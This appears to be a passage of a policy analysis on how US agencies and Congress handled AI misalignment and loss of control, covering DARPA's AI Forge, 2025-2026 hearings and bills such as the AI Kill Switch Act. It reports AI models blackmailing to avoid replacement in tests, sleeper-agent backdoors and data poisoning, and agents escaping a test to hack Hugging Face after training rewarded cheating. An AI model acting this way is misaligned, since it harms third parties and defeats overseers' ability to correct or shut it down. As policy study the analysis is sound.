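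The sceptics' prediction does hold in two of the robustness challenges. When O'Brien welcomed the Action Plan's item, he asked the government to add research on interactions among many AI agents, which he listed under security and reliability. DARPA included groups of agents, but mainly as something an enemy might subvert. Agents can also produce a bad result together when nobody has tampered with any of them. DARPA comes closest to covering this when it raises concern about errors that spread when one AI system builds parts of another.

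DARPA treats models that keep learning after deployment in much the same way. It holds that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to stop an enemy from corrupting the data. But such a model could also acquire a new goal from uncorrupted data, for example if officers gave higher ratings to an agent that never brought them bad news. This challenge does not cover that case, although the tests for goal drift might.

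### A second set of challenges

DARPA planned to revise the agenda every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the front page of the programme's online forum, lists nine challenges for the second cycle: two on interpretability, three on control, two on robustness, and two on a new subject, AI assurance. AI assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify trusting a system for a particular mission.

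Much of the assurance work comes from the first agenda. In June, checking scientific results that exceed human expertise was an interpretability challenge, and building a case for deploying a system was part of the work on testing. The new heading makes assurance look more like a separate discipline, one that engineers in aviation or nuclear power would recognise. It also draws attention to whether a system remains trustworthy, because one of the two challenges is to maintain mission assurance over time. A model that passed its tests may behave differently months later, after updates and new instructions.

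The control challenge "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation" is potentially more important for misalignment. The first agenda mentioned an AI scientist only as an example of what a secure container might have to hold. Controlling automated research is now a challenge in itself, and GovSignals places it under the question of how people can keep effective authority over agents as "automated AI capabilities grow". If the research is on AI, the challenge overlaps with the intelligence recursion, or AI building better AI, that worried Hendrycks and colleagues. It could equally cover an agent that runs chemistry experiments overnight. Either agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, but only the one doing AI research could produce a more capable successor.

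Other titles are more ambiguous. "Enforce Authorized Bounds" could describe work on a misaligned agent or on one that a hacker has taken over. "Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change" continues the June challenge on steerable models and is closer to the idea that an AI system should accept correction.

The programme continued under the same partners after CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is only slight evidence that the programme will last, because the president who launched it was still in office. The six-monthly revisions let DARPA respond quickly to new research, but they also allow a future programme manager to drop the language about unintended goals without closing the programme or asking Congress.

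### Money and awards

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities on 1 June, anticipated several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, however, the first cycle capped project budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Applicants estimated the cost of cloud computing separately.

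The nearly 130 responses DARPA received show that universities want to be eligible for the money. DARPA took them as proof of an urgent national demand to close what it calls the "mission-ready AI gap". But a response was at most eight pages long and did not commit the university to anything, and a university had good reason to reply whether its researchers worked on deceptive models or on defences against hackers. DARPA also asked each university to rank the three subjects by interest, and those rankings would be better evidence of what universities want to study.

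By late August 2026 the first round of applications had closed. The forum listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. More than a year had passed since the Action Plan, and in that time agents from several companies had broken out of their test environments. The programme's progress is slow by the standards of AI, though selection takes several steps. A governing council reviews short proposals, invites some teams to present their ideas in person or online, and chooses the winners. Riverside Research, which handles the applications, then negotiates a contract with each. A later version of the forum's front page sets out the second round of challenges and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule, but it lists no winners from the first round.

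The programme's published documents give expected award sizes but no total budget, so any total is an estimate. If "several" means five to ten projects a year, awards at the first cycle's limit would cost $7.5 million to $15 million. Ten awards of $3 million would cost $30 million. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the total defence request for the 2027 fiscal year at $1,450 billion. The highest of these estimates, $30 million, is about 0.002% of that request.

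Individual defence AI projects are also far larger than AI Forge. Puresource News reported a 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Pentagon's programme for cheap drones. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported another request, about 140 times the highest estimate for AI Forge. Congress may not fund these requests in full, and buying drones and building data centres costs more than paying researchers.

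Other research funding is a fairer comparison. Granted's *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* described a single announcement worth more than three times the highest estimate. The America First Policy Institute's proposal for research on interpretability, control and robustness would have cost around $50 million a year. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, had made awards by July 2026. Brooks's *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards* (2026) listed six projects involving the University of Southern California alone.

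AI Forge may help researchers more than its budget alone would, because DARPA also promises them access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, both of which university alignment researchers often lack. DARPA expects the winners to publish their work under permissive open-source licences, so other researchers should be able to check and use it. This partly addresses the fear that treating misalignment as a security threat will shut outsiders out of research on it, although only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project.

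The rules also limit how much of the money can go to misalignment. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, and it must address a single challenge. A university with three groups working on unintended goals and one working on poisoned data has to choose among them. The governing council then chooses among the universities, and it could follow the agenda while funding five good projects on resisting attackers and none on misaligned agents.

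### Alignment research or dependable military tools

AI Forge can be read as alignment research under another name. DARPA describes agents whose learned goals diverge from what their operators intend, and it wants to detect deception and keep human control of more capable systems. A researcher who had never worked with the military would recognise these problems. If a team discovers how to identify a model's goals, the method should work on an office assistant as well as on a drone, whatever the programme is called.

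The other reading is that DARPA wants dependable military tools, and that misalignment is one of several reasons a tool might fail soldiers. The subtitle of its control section is "Ensuring Reliable Performance". On its programme page, DARPA hypothesises that this research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, and tells companies that taking part will help them "expand national security credibility". Of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists, all but the NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence bodies. These sponsors have reason to prefer projects that help them field more AI.

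Much of the work would be the same on either reading. An agent that pursues its own goal in battle is a bad tool, so an army has a selfish reason to fund alignment research. This is probably why the item survived in an Action Plan devoted to speed. The White House only had to accept that generals would not trust a weapon they could not predict, not that AI might escape human control. This argument may be a more effective way to get misalignment research funded than a warning about extinction, but it is a security argument about usefulness rather than about the threat of losing control.

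The two readings differ when control gets in the way of a mission. DARPA wants containers that hold an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and corrections during use "without degrading mission performance". It accepts that checking every action could be too slow, and suggests that only high-stakes actions might need approval in advance, while people or other systems review the rest afterwards. This compromise is sensible for most tasks, but a misaligned agent could do harm through a series of small steps that each look harmless. A safeguard meant to protect people from such an agent would sometimes have to slow it down or stop it even when that disrupts the mission.

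The dependable-tools reading fits the programme's stated purpose better, but the alignment research is still genuine. The definitions of misspecified goals and internal misalignment are specific enough for a university to build a project around, and finding such goals would be useful far outside the armed forces. However, AI Forge imposes no duty to act on a discovery. If a team finds that an agent already in service has an unintended goal, the programme does not require the Pentagon to withdraw the agent or its developer to retrain it.

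## What happened when Congress heard about loss of control

AI Forge needed no vote in Congress, but a law requiring anyone to fix or withdraw a misaligned model would need one. Members of Congress had heard warnings about such models since 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. In July, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned the same subcommittee that people might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and in September 2024 former OpenAI insiders testified before it.

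Those hearings were about regulating AI. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a 25 June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), is a better test of the security frame because the committee exists to deal with a foreign rival. If misalignment could hold its members' attention, it could probably do so in other security institutions.

### Two opening statements

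Chairman John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. "We are in a new Cold War," he said, and every danger he described came from the CCP: stolen designs, smuggled chips, surveillance and propaganda. He promoted his Chip Security Act, which would make sellers verify where advanced chips are. He asked the witnesses about smuggling, exports, the last Cold War and immigration.

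Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, also spent much of his time on China and showed a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. But then he played a film clip he introduced as from *The Matrix*, and described a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

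Krishnamoorthi's demand would bind an American company even if no enemy existed, so it passes the fidelity check. But the bill that the two leaders, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar, were introducing that day was the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. A bill covering everyone's AI was still only Krishnamoorthi's plan.

### Four members out of fourteen

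Four of the fourteen members who spoke, two from each party, raised the possibility of an AI system resisting people or escaping their control, as did two of the three witnesses.

| Speaker | What they raised | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | A rogue AI army, and a test in which a model let a man die to save itself | No release until an AI is known to be safe, and a law on AGI |
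| Neal Dunn (Republican) | A test in which a model tried blackmail to avoid being turned off | To know whether he should worry |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" | Written answers |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI that does its own research "in ways sometimes that we can't control" | A way to harness such research and deny it to China, and a red line |
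| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | Systems "that human beings may lose control of" | A classified testing programme, and perhaps narrow talks with China |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Systems that take actions "not intended by their creators" | Federal testing that covers such behaviour |

This count leaves out Ritchie Torres, a Democrat who talked about superintelligence only as a prize for whichever country builds it first. It also leaves out Dusty Johnson, a Republican who said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked where data centres should be and whether safety would slow the country down.

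Even the members who raised loss of control tended to return to the subject of China. Dunn began with Claude, Anthropic's model, and said he was disturbed that "my computer could turn on me". Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies study this behaviour and publish their findings, but added that nobody would hear about it if it happened in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that an Anthropic team would need about a month to test one model for a hidden "sleeper agent", and Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

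Moran gave the clearest account of why the problem exists. He said that programmers used to write each rule that software followed, whereas an AI system effectively writes its own, and that such systems might soon do AI research. He then asked how the United States could best use that ability while keeping it from China, and what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the line was a system that could "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors, a limit that applies to any country. Moran agreed that this was critical, and finished by saying that the country had to win the race.

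Tokuda came closest to describing loss of control as a problem without an enemy. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's failure could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. But she had used most of her five minutes on agency budgets and energy, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), submitted that September, contains Clark's answers to two other members on military norms, the Chinese company DeepSeek and export controls, but does not include Tokuda's question.

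### Going faster, two races and "not sufficient"

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, did not raise loss of control. He thought the United States could fail by letting China go on stealing its technology, or by slowing down because "we take counsel of our fears". Johnson asked him whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed. "Absolutely," Mahnken said, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. He did worry that Chinese commanders would trust an algorithm's plan for a war and start one they could not win, which could happen without a misaligned model.

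Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial, military and political advantage, "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other was to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He recommended protecting American technology, promoting it and preparing for what might come. Protection meant stopping China from getting American chips and software, and promotion included deregulation and armed forces "twice as lethal at half the cost". He put loss of control under preparation, urging Congress to set up a classified programme "for measuring loss of control risk and weaponization risk".

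This was the day's most specific request about loss of control. It would have required government testers to look for loss of control even when no attacker was involved. Classifying the results would also have kept them from outside researchers, which is what critics of secret testing fear. Beall presumably judged that a committee worried about China would accept a classified programme more easily than a public one. He also chose his words carefully. When Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him about espionage, he thanked her for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because strong language made the stakes clear. But "weaponize" doesn't describe a model that has a goal nobody gave it, so the word makes misalignment even easier to overlook.

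In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark argued that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". He expected powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by late 2026 or early 2027. People could misuse it, and it could also do things its creators had not intended, which is close to the definition of misalignment.

Clark's example was a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers made it an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive was having an affair and would soon replace it with another system. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to preserve itself. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

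He then asked for tighter export controls, funding for CAISI to test models for security risks and behaviour like the blackmail, and faster use of AI across the government, above all in the intelligence agencies. Only the testing request depends on the blackmail result.

### Whether Clark held back

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted Wildeford and agreed that the hearing was unusual, but complained that Anthropic's Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink". In thezvi's view, Anthropic knows that the situation is worse than legislators realise and keeps quiet for strategic reasons.

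Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early to say, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. But he had just told the committee that transformative systems might be about eighteen months away. If experts took a year, Congress would then have perhaps six months to pass a law and put it into effect before those systems arrived.

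He also went beyond his evidence when he said of the blackmail that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Anthropic deserves credit for finding the behaviour and publishing it, but finding a fault does not remove it, and the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 came from American companies.

There is a reasonable case for Clark's restraint. Hinson pointed out that members of Anthropic's team had held roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much early AI safety work. She asked how the company managed "potential areas of conflict of interest". Clark answered that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Had he sounded frightened, he would have confirmed her suspicion and perhaps lost the committee's Republicans. Thezvi found Clark's answer "deeply disappointing", but accepted that he was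 in a "strategic bind".

Clark also used the race to argue for safety. He told Moran that an AI system that occasionally tries blackmail should not be designing its own successor, so a country that neglects the problem "will lose the race". He was right to say that Anthropic had contrived the test, because presenting the blackmail as Claude's ordinary behaviour would have misled the committee.

The reassurance he gave Dunn is harder to defend. If members need not worry because companies publish their research, Congress has little reason to pay a government centre to repeat the work. Clark could have stayed calm and still said that voluntary publication was not enough. His written answers in September focused more on security. He asked Congress to make CAISI permanent so that it could test for "national security relevant capabilities". He did not mention the blackmail, but the questions he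 was answering were about China and military AI.

### Hearings and a roundtable in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Main subject | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House China committee, hearing | Chinese theft, misuse and sabotage of American AI | Absent from the America First Policy Institute's testimony |
| 16 April | Two House Oversight subcommittees, roundtable | American growth and power | One member's question about "our own destruction" |
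| 4 June | House Homeland Security subcommittee, hearing | Cyber capability and misuse | One passing remark |
| 11 June | Senate Banking Committee, hearing | The economy, and chip sales to China | Absent from the senior Democrat's statement and questions |
| 30 September | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, hearing | AI agents that attack without orders | The main subject |

When the China committee returned to AI in April, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) described three dangers. The first is that Chinese companies copy American models by questioning them in bulk and training on the answers. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The second is that Chinese agents steal trade secrets and model weights. The third is that they might poison a model's training data, since researchers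 had planted hidden triggers in models of up to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 documents.

The third danger is Chinese sleeper agents, a warning that the America First Policy Institute repeated in its report the following month. Mahmood supported it with the Anthropic research that Clark had described to Dunn, in which training meant to remove a hidden trigger sometimes taught the model to conceal it. One witness's statement shows what an influential think tank thought this committee needed to know, though not what the members went on to ask.

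On the same day, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel whether people in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The event was an informal roundtable, though some accounts make it sound like a hearing. Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) calls it a joint subcommittee roundtable and lists "participants" instead of witnesses, and the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026) also calls it a roundtable. It was open to the public and streamed online.

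According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered Crane, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". Other members brought up pornographic deepfakes, energy use and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. That is a fear of losing control, though a model that refuses because its developer trained it to is doing what the developer intended.

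The hearing on 4 June is more troubling because its subject was so close to loss of control. The House Homeland Security Committee's cyber subcommittee met to discuss frontier models and AI agents that can find and exploit software flaws. In the full transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the speakers worry about criminals, Chinese hackers, unsafe code and government surveillance. The chairman, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said that in the wrong hands such a model "is a weapon". Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos, its most powerful hacking model, to Vladimir Putin.

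Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous system protecting a city's water supply malfunctioned, mistaking a clean system for a compromised one and shutting it down. The witness did not know. Loss of control came up only near the end, when Ogles, while talking about surveillance, said that nobody wanted to create "Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Nobody asked whether an agent might attack a company that its operator had not chosen as a target, which OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following month.

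A week after the cyber hearing, the Senate Banking Committee met to discuss "Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance" (Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, talked about electricity bills, jobs, the AI industry's debts and the danger of selling Nvidia's chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). One of the witnesses was Sarah Myers West, who had co-written the AI Now Institute's criticism of how AI companies use the word "safety". Warren asked her what would happen to ordinary families if an AI bubble burst.

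By 30 September, the Hugging Face attack had changed what Congress was discussing. A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", and Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined an invitation to testify. The chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, thought developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it". Such a rule would apply whether or not a human attacker was involved.

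Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research group, tried to shift the senators' attention away from the attack. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents had taken part, and that companies that automated AI research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. He said people would become like a board of directors for a company staffed only by AI, relying on the AI to explain what was going on. He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. The senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, as Mahnken had argued fifteen months earlier.

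### The same few people

Moolenaar introduced Beall to the China committee as a co-founder of Gladstone AI, the company that wrote the State Department's study of weaponisation and loss of control. Beall named the same two dangers in his request for classified testing. He was also on the panel at the April roundtable, where, according to the news report, he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Mahmood cited Gladstone AI twice in his testimony that day, both times on Chinese spying. Beall is connected to the study, the hearing and the roundtable, so they are not fully independent signs that Washington takes loss of control seriously.

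The members' questions also depended on the witnesses. Dunn took the blackmail story from Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi's question about the model that let a man die was based on another Anthropic experiment, and he had met Clark before the hearing. Tokuda based her question on Beall's written testimony. Hearings are supposed to work this way, and these exchanges suggest that a good witness can get legislators to ask about misalignment. But they are not evidence that several members had looked into the danger separately and reached the same view.

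### What Congress did afterwards

What happened to the requests is better evidence of uptake than the hearings themselves. Clark had asked Congress to invest in CAISI. Almost ten months later, Mahmood told the same committee that the centre had received $30 million in total, employed 20 to 30 people full-time and still needed Congress to authorise it. Beall had wanted classified tests for both weaponisation and loss of control. The classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measure hacking ability. They correspond to the part of Beall's request that concerned human enemies, whether or not he influenced them, but no policy corresponds to the part about loss of control.

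Several members discussed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws at the 2025 hearing, and within days the Senate voted to remove it from the budget bill. Many state officials had campaigned against the moratorium for their own reasons, so the vote should not be credited to the hearing.

Congressional attention rose sharply in September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing on the dangers with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described it as private, so it would leave less of a public record than a roundtable. *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026) found "little agreement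 over whether, or how, Washington should intervene".

Part of the difficulty is how Congress divides its work. The China committee asked about theft, the cyber subcommittee about hacking and the banking committee about debt and chips, each keeping to the part of AI it is responsible for. The "Rogue AI" hearing was held by a subcommittee that also covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The Center for American Progress paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published late in 2026, proposes a new committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research, which would at least make one committee responsible for loss of control.

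## Bills and executive action after the incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, members of Congress had two reasons to legislate on AI loss of control. Advocates had told them for years that it threatened national security, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The date of a bill helps to separate the two influences, because a bill written before the disclosure could not have been a response to it.

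| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce an AI evaluation bill | None |
| December 2025 | The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders a Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Law |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs an order on reviewing advanced models, and a draft of the Great American AI Act bears the same date | Order in force, with voluntary reviews; none for the draft |
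| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, but lifted within weeks |
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclose the intrusion | |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | None |
| 3 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | None |
| 29 September | President Trump and leading AI companies sign an accord | Voluntary |

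### Before the incident

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill almost ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. According to AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would run classified tests of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to estimate how likely each was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, "scheming behavior" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system), weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence,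 "including potential nationalization".

The bill would create the kind of classified testing programme that Mark Beall had requested from the House China committee three months earlier. But its sponsors presented security as only one of several reasons for it. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Hawley as saying that "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" must not come second to AI. Blumenthal mentioned infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Distrust of large technology companies seems to have done at least as much as national security arguments to get AI systems' unintended goals included in the bill.

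The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, reviewed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a system or used it internally. This gap proved important, because the system mainly responsible for the July intrusion was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

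Congress passed one relevant measure before the incident. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how advanced AI may develop, including into artificial general intelligence, and prepare a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's. The policy must also address the risks of those systems, which could include a military model with unintended goals. But the committee advises one department on its own use of AI, so creating it put no duty on a company whose model escapes.

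The executive branch acted more forcefully in June 2026, mainly out of concern about hacking. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, quotes the 2 June order's warning of "new national security considerations". The order's classified tests concern "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that the president had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead.

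Those tests have some bearing on loss of control, since an agent that can break into other computers could do more harm if it escaped. But the army's spare-parts agent might be bad at hacking and so never come up for review.

Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June.

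This was the most forceful action in the sequence. It concerned misuse, and officials took it without a new law. Before July, security arguments had led the executive branch to act against misuse. A bill in Congress had addressed misalignment, but it was justified only partly on security grounds.

### From "cyber incident" to "warning shot"

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the agent had been running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an internal test of hacking ability. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, to the point of taking the answers from Hugging Face's database.

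Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used different language, describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the incident as a "warning shot". It said that highly capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". By then OpenAI had traced part of the cause of the models' behavior to training that had rewarded cheating. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had carried out their own investigation.

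The incident began as a security matter, and the investigation led to a fuller account of misalignment. Sceptics of the security frame expect the opposite, though this investigation took place inside a company that employs alignment researchers. A government office that received only the July statement would have had good reason to classify the incident as hacking. Anthropic also disclosed four cases of its own models entering outside systems during tests.

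Lawmakers described the problem in different ways and so sought different remedies. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reported on two letters, with 51 signatures in total, that asked how the agents had escaped and whether anyone was monitoring them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, saw the problem as one of containment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he wanted to add containment to the bill, which was already before the House, and have a committee take it up in September.

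Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act to help organisations that use AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for deploying agents securely. This guidance could help a bank that runs an AI agent, for example, but the July agents were in their developer's own test, and Hugging Face had not deployed them.

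### A bill older than the incident it cites

The AI Kill Switch Act looks like the clearest response to the incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they said the bill addressed the problems caused by the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's hacking-capable models.

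The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu published is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems that same week. The incident gave the sponsors a good time to introduce the bill and a vivid reason to support it, but it did not shape the text. The export controls could have, since they came a month earlier and, according to the press release, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

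National security was only part of the case for the bill. Of the seven people quoted in the press release, only Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute mentioned it. Lieu talked about catastrophic harm and Moran about stewardship. Beall, who had used stronger language before the China committee, now compared the bill to a car's brakes and said it would let American AI accelerate.

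Moran's co-sponsorship of the bill is some evidence that security hearings can have a lasting effect. He raised the possibility of AI escaping control at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the bill, which would apply to American companies whether or not China was involved. He may have had other reasons, but of the members who raised the danger that day, he has the most direct connection to a later bill about it.

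### What the Department of Homeland Security could do

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company that operates it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

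Companies that meet the test would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. They would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
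- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

The secretary could order any of those steps, as long as they were proportionate, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and records for investigators, and tell its users. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

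The bill would create a more accountable way to shut down a model than the export controls of June. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and a court could overturn it. The public would still learn little, because companies' non-public submissions would be exempt from freedom of information requests. But the bill would address some of the objections to secret and discretionary security powers without removing those powers.

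The bill would add these provisions to the part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency's director would write the rules and carry out the secretary's powers. The agency usually protects networks from hackers, but the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers misalignment even when there is no attacker, foreign government or faulty code. The agency, already short of staff after the Trump administration's cuts, would therefore have to hire people who understand why models acquire unintended goals.

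A shutdown order would also have limited reach. It could make a company stop its own computers, but it could not stop a sovereign agent running on rented servers abroad, which is when people would most need a way to shut an AI down.

### What counts as losing control

The two bills that define loss of control do so very differently, and a major draft from the same period does not define it.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
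|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, such as breaking a rule, exceeding the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals or subverting shutdown | Pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | Listed as a "critical safety incident" but not defined |
| Behaviour during structured testing | Counts | Does not count | Not addressed in the definition |
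| Deception by the model | A separate kind of incident | A separate kind of incident, if the model conceals something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Not listed as an incident |

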